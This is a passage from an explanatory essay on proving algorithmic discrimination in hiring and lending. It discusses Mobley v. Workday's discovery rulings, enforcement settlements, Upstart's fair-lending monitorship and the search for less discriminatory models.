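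Knowing the names of the features would matter most when the employer has to justify the test. An employer can defend a score by saying that it identifies people who resemble its best staff, but would find it harder to explain why a software developer should pop balloons in a particular way. A court might also ask, as the Supreme Court did in *Dothard*, why the employer did not test the relevant ability directly. New York's law requires limited disclosure. Employers must tell candidates which "job qualifications and characteristics" a tool will assess, but they could presumably comply by listing risk tolerance and processing speed, without disclosing whether the model prefers cautious people or bold ones.

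The feature names would also help a plaintiff propose an alternative, though the company's own records might be more useful here. Its software tried many models for each role and logged their performance. The Northeastern auditors produced an example of what such records might contain when they retrained one client's model on data with the gaps filled in differently. Wilson and colleagues report that one of the new models was clearly fairer if the client took only the top 20% of players, and was almost as accurate overall, at 71% compared with 72%. But it correctly identified only 68% of the client's good employees, compared with 75% for the original. A court would have to decide whether the new model would serve the employer's purpose as well.

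## Workday: suing over a screening system the plaintiffs cannot inspect

Pymetrics chose to give researchers its applicants' results, but applicants who believe a vendor's software rejected them unlawfully have to get such data through a court. *Mobley v. Workday* shows how hard that can be. Workday sells software for managing staff and hiring. The plaintiffs allege that its AI features disadvantage applicants who are black, female, over 40 or disabled. Workday denies this, and after nearly four years no court has decided whether the disparities exist.

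The case concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight grades how well an application fits the job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools make no hiring decisions, look only at qualifications, and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability.

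### A vendor as its customers' agent

Derek Mobley is a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and never got past the screening stage. Some rejections came outside business hours, and at least one came within an hour of his application. He sued Workday in February 2023 under Title VII, the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination, and other laws.

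These statutes regulate employers and employment agencies, and Law and the Workplace (2025) notes that Mobley did not allege that Workday was his employer. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because it neither showed that the statutes covered Workday nor identified a specific practice that caused a disparity. Mobley amended the complaint, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting him.

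In July 2024 Lin let the case go ahead on a different theory, that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used it. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She held that Workday was not an employment agency, since nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those of disparate impact.

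Lin accepted the use of algorithmic screening tools as the specific practice. For the disparity and its cause, she relied on "the sheer number of rejections and the timing of those decisions" and on the allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data. The rejections are weak statistical evidence. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently, 100 straight rejections would happen about once in 2,700 tries. For someone who applied only for jobs where 2% of applicants succeed, the chance would be 13%. Neither calculation compares Mobley with anyone outside the protected groups. However, a complaint only has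 to be plausible, and an applicant who has seen none of the vendor's records could hardly have offered more.

### The age collective and the rulings of 2026

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join his age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as a low bar, which Mobley met by alleging that Workday's recommendation system amounted to a single policy applied to all of them. That July, Lin extended the group to include people whom the HiredScore features had scored, ranked or screened. More than 15,000 people have joined.

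A common system may help plaintiffs. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as a class, largely because local managers had decided pay and promotions at their own discretion. Software used by thousands of employers could supply the common policy that was missing in that case. But the certification is only preliminary, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that a court looks more closely after the two sides exchange evidence.

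Lin ruled on two further motions to dismiss in 2026. In March she rejected Workday's argument that the age statute allows employees but not applicants to claim disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have accepted that argument, so Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* is too harsh in treating it as close to frivolous. Those courts' rulings don't bind Lin, but the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from her court, could eventually agree with them. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately.

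The March ruling also dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, because the complaint did not explain how screening software could detect either condition. The plaintiff amended it to allege that the tools can pick up proxies such as medical leave, and Lin allowed the claim on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Lin struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

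In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters at each employer make the decisions, and that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

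That comparison proves little, because rejection is the usual result of a job application with or without AI. A better test would compare the gap in selection rates between older and younger applicants at the 112 employers with the same gap at the other employers. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### The discovery order of 29 May 2026

The plaintiffs tried to get the data for such a test through discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused most of what they asked for. The table shows what each item could have contributed to the three steps of a disparate-impact case under Title VII.

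| Evidence sought | Ruling | Possible use | Remaining route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-test data | Privileged | Step one: a disparity in the tool's scores. Step three: signs that a fairer version exists | The plaintiffs' own tests |
| Customers' applicant data | Outside Workday's control | Step one: selection rates. Step three: trying out alternatives | Subpoenas to employers |
| Applicants' names | Request moot | Step one: estimating race or sex where records lack it | Subpoenas to employers |
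| Workday's own workforce filings | Workday must produce them | Step one: weak evidence about one employer | None needed |

The third step does not apply to the age claim. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that the age statute permits disparate-impact claims, but that an employer can defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less harmful alternative existed. The 15,000 people in the collective therefore most need evidence of the disparity.

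Workday tests the three features for bias under its lawyers' direction. Beeler agreed with the plaintiffs that the test data had "probative value", although it was "not the best evidence" of disparate impact, but she held that attorney-client privilege protected it. The order covered the data, code and results of the tests. It did not decide whether the plaintiffs could inspect the scoring models, although Houston Harbaugh, a law firm, describes the protected material as the "guts" of Workday's AI program.

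Privilege normally covers what a client and lawyer tell each other but leaves the underlying facts open to discovery. The plaintiffs argued that test data are facts. Favro explains in *AI Governance* that Beeler disagreed because the lawyers had selected the data, and handing it over might reveal their thinking. Workday had also shared the material only with people who needed it for legal advice, and had not given it to a regulator. The plaintiffs pointed to a fact sheet in which Workday says it tests for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege.

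The loss may matter less at the first step than it seems, because a set of records chosen by Workday's lawyers might differ from the applicants at any one employer as much as pymetrics' bias group did. Losing any record of a version that scored more fairly may matter more.

*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* advises other companies to organize their testing in the same way. But if engineers used the results to redesign the product, the tests would look more like ordinary business. A company that wanted to cite good results in its defence would also normally have to disclose them. Companies have a reason to cite good results in California, where regulations have made anti-bias testing relevant to discrimination claims and defences since October 2025.

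**Applicant data.** A party to a lawsuit must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday had received the applicants' data from its customers, but CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that under Workday's standard contract, each customer owns its content. The contract allows disclosure when the law requires it, and the plaintiffs argued that a court order would meet that condition. Beeler asked instead whether Workday had a legal right to obtain the data on demand, and found that it did not, partly because customers could go to court to stop a disclosure.

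The ruling on agency lets the plaintiffs sue one vendor for screening on behalf of hundreds of employers, but they have to collect the evidence from the employers. Some employers they subpoenaed had already told them to ask Workday. Employers should find it harder to give that answer now, and Beeler encouraged the two sides to work together on the problem. Even so, 112 employers could each object to the cost or scope of a subpoena. The plaintiffs would also have to compare applicants position by position, as in the pymetrics study.

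According to Workday's November filings, the data the plaintiffs obtained lack even the applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. The members of the collective can state their own ages, but they are all 40 or over, and a selection rate for older applicants is of little use without one for younger applicants to compare it with. People with many rejections were also probably more likely to join the collective. Graduation years might serve as a rough substitute for age if employers' records include them.

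Beeler did not have to rule on applicants' names, because the plaintiffs had said in their subpoenas that they did not need the names. That concession may hurt their case if many applicants did not state their race, because the plaintiffs would then have to estimate it without names.

**Workforce filings.** Beeler ordered Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports, which large employers file with the EEOC to show their headcount by job category, race and sex, along with its records for the office that oversees federal contractors. She reasoned that Workday uses the same tools as its customers, so the documents are relevant to what it knew about possible disparities. But a plaintiff need not prove knowledge in a disparate-impact case, and Lin had dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination two years earlier.

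The filings are also weak evidence of a disparity. EEO-1 reports do not record age, and they count employees rather than applicants. Counts of employees are the kind of evidence that failed in *Wards Cove*. The contractor records would be more useful if they include applicants and hires, but they would still describe only Workday's own hiring. Three weeks later, Lin struck out the theory that Workday was liable for its own hiring.

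None of the disputed items mainly concerned the second step, where the defendant has the burden of proof and so benefits less from secrecy. But the case will reach that step only if the plaintiffs first prove a disparity.

### Two arguments about opaque systems

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager may hide the reason for rejecting someone, or may not know it. An investigator can rerun software with one fact about the applicant changed, which nobody can do with a manager's decision. The software's builders also have to choose what it predicts, which inputs it may use and which past cases it learns from. An investigator can examine those choices even if the finished model is too complex to read, as the IRS researchers did when they varied the target.

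Kleinberg and co-authors made this argument conditional on rules that would require companies to keep their data and open their design choices to inspection. The May order shows why such rules matter. Workday has tested its tools for bias, as the argument would recommend, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. Software has still helped them more modestly. The time stamps on Mobley's rejections helped his complaint survive, and Lin let thousands of applicants proceed together partly because they shared the same system. A hundred human recruiters acting separately would probably have left neither kind of evidence.

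Selmi argues that existing discrimination law can handle opaque systems. Lin's rulings support this on the elements of the claim. She did not ask Mobley which input caused his rejections, and he has not yet needed the exception for decision processes whose parts cannot be separated. But plaintiffs who don't have to explain the model must still prove a disparity, and the law has so far given them little help with that.

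The plaintiffs do not know how many older and younger applicants Workday's system rejected, and the obstacles to finding out are a contract and a rule of civil procedure. The difficulty has little to do with machine learning, because the plaintiffs would still lack these numbers if Workday published a scoring rule eight lines long.

### Fifteen enforcement actions

Government investigators have stronger powers to demand records, but the EEOC no longer uses them in cases like this one. In September 2025 it told its staff to close all investigations of disparate impact. An Amazon delivery driver sued to reopen hers, and Maatman and colleagues report that a federal judge dismissed the case and suggested that she sue Amazon herself.

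Chien and colleagues describe how plaintiffs in earlier cases obtained their evidence. They searched legal databases and the web up to May 2025 and chose 15 civil actions, including *Mobley*, but do not claim that the list is complete. At least six of the actions had settled, and none of the listed outcomes is a court's finding that an algorithm discriminated.

The most thorough access they describe went to a regulator. When customers complained that Apple's credit card discriminated against women, New York's financial regulator investigated. The bank behind the card identified the factors behind its decision on each complainant, such as income or missed payments, and the regulator ran a regression on the lending decisions. It found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticized the card's customer service and transparency. Borrowers suing Navy Federal Credit Union could cite an analysis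 of public data before discovery began, because federal law makes mortgage lenders report their decisions. No comparable national law covers job applications.

One of the 15 cases required hardly any data. The EEOC accused iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, of programming its recruiting software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. According to the agency's complaint, a rejected applicant reapplied, changing only the date of birth to a later one, and got an interview. This kind of test can reveal a fixed age limit, but it would be much less informative against Workday, whose features produce grades that applicants do not see and might not use date of birth as an input.

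Investigators in the other cases often had to work with incomplete records. Chien and colleagues blame both poor documentation and deliberate withholding, and note that some people never learn that an algorithm was involved. Allstate, an insurer accused of charging minority customers too much, had no record of its policyholders' race, so the settlement could not provide for notifying the people affected. Scores built on other scores are another problem. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, used credit histories, so a disparity in its scores could have begun with the credit bureaus.

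The settlements mostly changed what the companies did:

| Company | Alleged harm | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRent | Low scores for black and Hispanic tenants with housing vouchers | $2.28 million, and changes to the scoring of voucher holders |
| Allstate | Higher premiums for minority customers | A new pricing algorithm |
| Meta | Housing adverts shown unevenly by race and sex | A $115,054 penalty, and a system to reduce the unevenness |
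| Rite Aid | Facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as suspects, especially black, Latino, Asian and female shoppers | A five-year ban on using the technology |

None of these terms requires a model that outsiders can interpret. Meta's settlement comes closest to a continuing audit because it requires the company to compare the people who were eligible to see an advert with those who saw it, by sex and by race estimated from surnames and addresses. An auditor can check that comparison without knowing how the system selects viewers. The employers that use Workday would have to supply the equivalent figures for job applicants, and they are not defendants in the case.

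### Could a court order a surrogate?

Chien and colleagues call for methods that can test a system using only its inputs and outputs. A court might try to meet that need by ordering a surrogate of Workday's scoring system. To fit one to past decisions, an expert would need the résumé and job posting for each application, the resulting score, the employer's settings and the software version in use. The expert would also need applicants' race, sex or age to check how closely the surrogate matches the system for each group. But Beeler found that most of these records are outside Workday's control. If the plaintiffs had them, they could measure the disparity directly and would need a surrogate only to explain it.

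A more promising approach would be to have Workday run its software on applications that the plaintiffs supply. The federal discovery rules allow a party to "test, or sample" electronic material that the other side controls, and Workday controls its own models. Testing the plaintiffs' applications would reveal nothing about what Workday's lawyers were thinking, so the reasons for the privilege ruling would not apply. Workday would probably object that its models are trade secrets, but a judge can allow only a neutral expert to access them.

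Suppose the expert takes 2,000 résumés from members of the age collective and makes a copy of each without the graduation year and other dates that suggest the applicant's age. The software scores both versions against the same job posting. For each pair, the expert records whether only one version reached the grade that employers treat as a good match. If b is the number of pairs in which only the copy without dates did so, and c is the number in which only the original did, then

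z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

With b = 160 and c = 100, z is about 3.7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though the pass rates differ by only three percentage points. If two separate groups of 2,000 people each had passed at rates of 50% and 53%, the ordinary z-test would give 1.9, just short of the usual cutoff. Pairing is more sensitive because each résumé serves as its own comparison. The result would be good evidence that dates affect the scores, which is relevant to causation.

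The expert could then use many more altered résumés to fit a surrogate with readable inputs, such as years since graduation, gaps in employment and listed skills. The expert would have the full text of every résumé, but these inputs might miss wording that affects the score, so they would have to measure the surrogate's fidelity on résumés not used to fit it. Two companies built the three features, and each feature would need at least one surrogate. The proposed classes also go back six years, so Workday would have to restore old versions of its software, if it has kept them.

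Even a very faithful surrogate would not show who applied for each job or whether recruiters followed the scores, since an employer might have switched on Spotlight and then ignored it. To prove a disparity in actual hiring, the plaintiffs would still need records from a sample of employers, though a court may be more willing to enforce those subpoenas once a test has shown that the software responds to signs of age. For the race and sex claims, the plaintiffs could eventually propose a fairer scoring rule at the third step. They would then need employers' records of worker performance to show that the rule picks good workers as well as Workday's does.

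## Upstart: the search for a less discriminatory credit model

Upstart runs an American lending platform whose machine-learning model decides who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. Between December 2020 and March 2024, Upstart let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax test the model for discrimination and publish the methods. The firm found a disparity for Black applicants and an alternative model that would have reduced it. Relman Colfax and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy a lender has to give up for such an alternative.

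### The model and the monitoring agreement

Banks make the loans on Upstart's platform and either keep them or pass them to investors. Upstart (2020) told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, that every loan helps train one shared model. The model predicts whether an applicant will default and whether they will repay early, which costs the lender interest. Pricing software turns these predictions into an interest rate, and applicants whose rate exceeds every eligible bank's maximum get no loan. A disparity in the predictions can therefore appear in approvals or in prices, depending on the banks' maximum rates.

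The model uses education as well as credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a non-profit, reported that people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but it began grouping colleges by graduates' incomes instead of average admission-test scores. It also adjusted the model for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. The monitors did not test whether these changes reduced any disparity.

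The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund then negotiated outside monitoring of Upstart. Their *Auditing Agreement* (2020) required Upstart to provide loan-level data, pay up to $1.75 million for the monitoring and adopt the monitors' recommendations. Upstart could withhold source code and other technical details unless the monitors decided they needed them. In return, the two groups promised not to sue over the platform's lending while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and sue over the lending, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart comply.

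The agreement stated that the monitors' work created no attorney-client privilege, the protection that keeps Workday's bias tests from the plaintiffs in *Mobley*. But it barred the public reports from giving Upstart's specific test results, so readers can learn that a ratio fell below a threshold, though not by how much.

### The disparity for Black applicants

The first results appeared in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). Like the IRS, Upstart does not record race, so the monitors estimated it from surnames and addresses and gave each applicant a fractional weight in each racial group. They estimated sex from first names and took age from dates of birth.

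The monitors compared approval rates without adjusting for income or credit history. Adjusting would have assumed that the model's use of those inputs was justified, when a different model might use them with less effect on Black applicants. They looked for an alternative model if an impact ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant. They chose a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule because it is easier to build and test alternatives to an automated model than to a human hiring process.

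Black applicants and women had lower approval rates in early 2021, but only the approval-rate ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Differences in interest rates stayed within the monitors' limits. The ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90 in early 2022.

Six months before the first results, Girouard (2021), Upstart's chief executive, had told Congress that the company had shown the CFPB that its model caused no "unlawful" disparate impact. His statement is consistent with the monitors' finding, because a disparity is not unlawful in itself. After the monitors published their finding, Upstart called such disparities "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. In an initial report, Relman Colfax had already rejected the comparison with the industry. Traditional credit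 scores also produce racial disparities, so a model that does no worse may still have a less discriminatory alternative.

### Testing the inputs as proxies

The monitors also asked whether any input acted as a proxy for a protected characteristic, which could be disparate treatment. They trained simple models to predict each applicant's race, sex or age from Upstart's inputs. They call these surrogate models, although the models do not imitate Upstart's decisions.

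The table shows how well the models did. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, with recall R, the share of true cases it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 1 is perfect. The first column of results comes from guessing at random in proportion to each group's size.

| What the model predicts | Guessing | Logistic regression | Random forest |
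|---|---|---|---|
| Race or national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Whether the person is 62 or older | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitors concluded that the inputs predict age well but add little to predictions of race or sex. That conclusion seems reasonable for race, though the race labels were estimates, and errors in them would make the inputs look less informative than they are. It is more debatable for sex, where the score rose by a tenth.

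Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes a further test for age. The monitors trained the model separately on people under 62 and people 62 or older, each time with and without the inputs that best predicted age. Removing those inputs made at least one of the models less accurate. The inputs therefore help predict repayment among people in the same age group, which they would not do if they were useful only for telling older applicants from younger ones. As a precaution, the monitors still recommended a tighter cap on unconventional inputs such as graduation year. A cap makes the model treat everyone who graduated more than a certain number of years ago alike.

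These tests examine one input at a time, but a complex model also combines inputs. Two inputs that predict race poorly on their own may predict it better together, and the monitors could not check the combinations inside Upstart's model. They suggested that Upstart weigh this risk, and the feasibility of a more interpretable model, against the benefits of the complex one. A model that adds up one-variable curves has no hidden combinations, so testing each input would cover everything the model uses.

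Upstart's model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, even though none of its inputs strongly predicted race. Many weak correlations can add up to a large gap without any one input being a proxy for race, so a readable list of inputs would not have revealed the disparity.

### Model multiplicity and the duty to search

If no single input causes the disparity, the remedy may be a different model. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that a less discriminatory one is almost always available because of model multiplicity. Developers choose among many inputs, settings and methods, and different choices can produce models that make the same number of mistakes but about different people. A change made for fairness therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, though developers often assume it must because they think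 each prediction problem has one best solution.

Suppose five white and five Black people apply for loans, and a lender approves anyone with a predicted chance of default below 30%. Three models make these predictions:

| Applicant | What happened | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 1 | Repaid | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| White 2 | Repaid | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| White 3 | Repaid | 15% | 18% | 20% |
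| White 4 | Repaid | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| White 5 | Defaulted | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| Black 1 | Repaid | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Black 2 | Repaid | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Black 3 | Repaid | 40% | 25% | 22% |
| Black 4 | Defaulted | 55% | 45% | 28% |
| Black 5 | Defaulted | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| **Correct decisions** | | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **White approval rate** | | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| **Black approval rate** | | 40% | 60% | 80% |
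| **Impact ratio** | | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Models 1 and 2 each approve seven people, six of whom repay, so they are equally useful to the lender. Model 1 wrongly rejects a Black applicant, while Model 2 wrongly rejects a white one, and the gap in approval rates is 60 points under Model 1 but 20 under Model 2. A lender that tested only for accuracy would have no reason to notice the difference. Model 3 closes the gap, but it does so by approving one more person who defaults.

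Black and colleagues conclude that companies should have a legal duty to look for models like Model 2 in employment, housing and credit. Under their proposal, a defendant trying to justify a model at the second step of a disparate-impact case would have to show that it had reasonably searched for alternatives before using the model. New regulations on algorithms would also require companies to search for less discriminatory models and adopt them.

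The practical case for this duty is strong because developers already train and compare many versions of a model, whereas rejected applicants usually lack the data, money and computing power to build even one. The legal case is less certain. Title VII requires the plaintiff to demonstrate an alternative, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet ruled on a duty to search. Their best argument is that a disparity is hardly necessary if the company could have avoided it at no cost but never looked for an alternative.

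### Two alternatives to Upstart's model

To search for a less discriminatory model, the monitors built a copy of Upstart's model, trained versions of it with different settings and combinations of inputs, and measured each version's accuracy and disparities. They then retrained promising versions in Upstart's systems and ran the predictions through its pricing software, so the final results did not depend on how closely their copy matched the original.

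The monitors would not recommend a version that created a new disparity of more than 10% for another group. Without such a threshold, even a tiny loss to one group could block a large gain for another. In their example, the rule allows a new model that raises the impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

Two of the versions stood out. Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score, on which lower is better.

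| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Better | At least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit figures are based on the assumption that Upstart's existing model predicts borrowers' behaviour perfectly. The monitors knew this was false because the model had predicted too many defaults in a test on past loans. Upstart would have gained from either version, because it earns a fee on every loan.

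Model 2 was essentially as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. Model 4 missed more of the people who defaulted but wrongly flagged fewer of those who repaid. The monitors favoured Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before they finished, so they recommended that the company apply their method to future versions instead.

### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

The main federal law on discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. At the time, the commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, said that a practice might be illegal if the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" with less disparate impact. Neither the courts nor the regulators had said how close an alternative model's accuracy had to be to the original's.

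The monitors used the uncertainty in Upstart's measurements to limit how much worse an alternative model's error score could be. They divided its past loans into five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. The error score varied from part to part, and the average had a standard error of 10 points. They reasoned that Upstart had accepted that much uncertainty when it adopted the model, so a court might find that any alternative within 10 points served its business equally well. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

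Upstart objected that the monitors should compare the two models on the same loans. Suppose its model has error scores of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on the five parts, and an alternative scores 5 points worse on each. The average for Upstart's model is 500, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 505 passes the monitors' test. But the alternative is worse on every part, so it does seem to be less accurate.

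Upstart has the better statistical argument. Some loans are harder to predict than others for any model, and that variation does not make two models equivalent. The monitors' limit on lost accuracy also depends on how many test results a lender uses. The monitors calculated that it would fall from 10 points to about 5 if Upstart used 15 results instead of 5, and Model 2 would then only just pass. A lender could lower the limit further by running more tests, although the monitors warn that repeated tests on the same loans make the limit look smaller than it should.

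Upstart's statistical argument does not settle the legal question, because a measurable difference can be too small to affect the business. Some other lenders accept a drop of up to 5% in their accuracy measure, the same drop they would tolerate before rebuilding a model for ordinary reasons. That seems better than either side's approach, because it holds a lender to a standard it already uses. Upstart's own practice suggests a much smaller tolerance. It usually does not adopt a new model unless the error score improves by at least 1 point, because a smaller gain does not justify an update. Upstart would therefore have little basis to object to an alternative that was worse by half a point, but it could object to Model 2.

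The disagreement lasted until the end of the monitoring. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that Upstart refused to adopt the monitors' accuracy standard but adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever an impact ratio falls below 0.90. Upstart instead proposed a programme of lower rates for traditionally disadvantaged applicants, identified partly by neighbourhood, but the monitors and the two groups declined to work on or endorse it.

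Developers tune their existing model to score as well as possible on their chosen measure, so an alternative usually does at least slightly worse on it. The monitors therefore warn that if a lender insists on exactly equal accuracy, it will rarely adopt an alternative, and its tests may be "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its stricter method could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitors did not verify this. The duty that Black and colleagues propose would face the same problem, because a lender could search thoroughly, find Model 2, and reject it for being 4.8 points worse.

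### Alternatives that look better only on old data

A search can also find apparent improvements that are only measurement error. Suppose a lender trains 1,000 versions of a model, all with a true impact ratio of 0.80, and the ratio it measures for each is typically off by 0.02 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the highest measured ratio will be about 0.86. The lender might adopt that version and see no improvement with new applicants.

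Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that the problem can be much worse in court. By the time of a lawsuit, the plaintiff may have both the data used to build the model and a record of the applicants it later evaluated. The plaintiff could then propose a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid and everyone in the new data. If no two applicants are identical, this rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless to a lender. Although no court would accept so crude a rule, a sufficiently flexible model can memorize data in much the same way without making it obvious.

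The usual safeguard is to test a model on data not used to build it. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court has no such data if both sides have already seen all the data. It also cannot rely on the outcomes of recent loans, because borrowers take years to repay and nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. They conclude that no formula can define a less discriminatory alternative, so a court has to judge whether a proposed model would reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, partly by asking how complex it is compared with the original.

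This gives a readable model an advantage as evidence. A rule with eight conditions has little capacity to memorize data on thousands of borrowers, and a judge can see whether any condition looks contrived. Simplicity doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on new data, though, and Laufer and colleagues note recent research suggesting that some very large models also do.

Upstart's monitors tried to check their alternatives on later loans. They trained a version of the existing model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018, then tested both on loans from early 2019. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on the older loans but only 0.4 points worse on the newer ones. But the monitors had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so the later loans were not a fully independent test of the alternative. A cleaner test would fix both models in advance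 and run them on the next few months' applicants. That would measure the disparity immediately, though the lender would still have to wait to compare accuracy.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding a less discriminatory model can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but argue that this is unlikely to prevent a useful search in practice. When they generated alternative models at random from real data, some had smaller disparities on new cases, occasionally with no loss of performance. A lender can therefore conduct a reasonable search even if it cannot prove it found the best model.

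### Estimating the trade-off with small models

Most plaintiffs cannot search for alternative models as the monitors did. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less resource-intensive way to show that an alternative exists. Each possible model is a point on a graph, with disparity on the horizontal axis and prediction error on the vertical axis. The lower left edge is the Pareto frontier, where lower disparity is possible only with higher error. If the defendant's model is well above this edge, better models exist.

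Locating the frontier would normally mean training many models as large as the defendant's. Cen and colleagues instead derive a scaling law, a formula that predicts how large models will perform from the behaviour of small ones. Their formula gives an upper limit on the frontier based on the size of the model and the amount of training data. An auditor trains as few as seven small models, uses their results to estimate the unknown numbers in the formula, and calculates where the frontier should be for a model of the defendant's size.

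The formula measures disparity by the gap in selection rates. It measures error by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. If yᵢ is 1 for a borrower who defaults and 0 for one who repays, and pᵢ is the predicted chance of default, the error for n borrowers is

L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

With natural logarithms, a borrower who defaults adds 0.11 to the sum if the model predicted a 90% chance of default, but 2.30 if it predicted a 10% chance.

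The auditor needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the total amount of training data. The defendant would have to supply everything except perhaps the test data, but not the model itself. A judge might find that easier to order than the access Upstart gave its monitors. In a case against Workday, however, the company's customers own much of the data a plaintiff would need.

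Title VII requires an actual alternative that the employer could refuse to adopt, and the method does not produce one. A plaintiff might have more success using the estimate to persuade a judge to order better access. Cen and colleagues derived the formula from specific assumptions about how the data arise, and they have so far tested it only on synthetic data. It still held in simulations that violated those assumptions, but a court would probably want to see it work on real applicants before relying on it.

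### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

A lender that wants to reduce a disparity might instead ask which inputs cause it. Many companies sell software that they say can answer this question for opaque models. FinRegLab, a research non-profit, and the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested such software in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in 2022. They used credit bureau records to build models, ranging from logistic regressions to neural networks, that predicted credit card default. Seven companies applied their own tools, and the researchers also tried free ones.

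To check an explanation, the researchers changed the inputs that a tool had identified and recorded how much the prediction moved. If it moved much more than when they changed randomly chosen inputs, the tool had found something the model used. Some tools passed this test reliably, even on complex models, but others did not, and no tool was best at every task. Good tools sometimes identified different inputs for the same decision, because many items in a credit record contain much the same information.

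The better tools could also identify inputs associated with disparities between groups. But dropping those inputs made the models less accurate and did little to reduce the disparities, probably because of the same overlap. Automated searches across many versions of a model worked better, giving lenders a choice of models with smaller disparities and a modest loss of accuracy.

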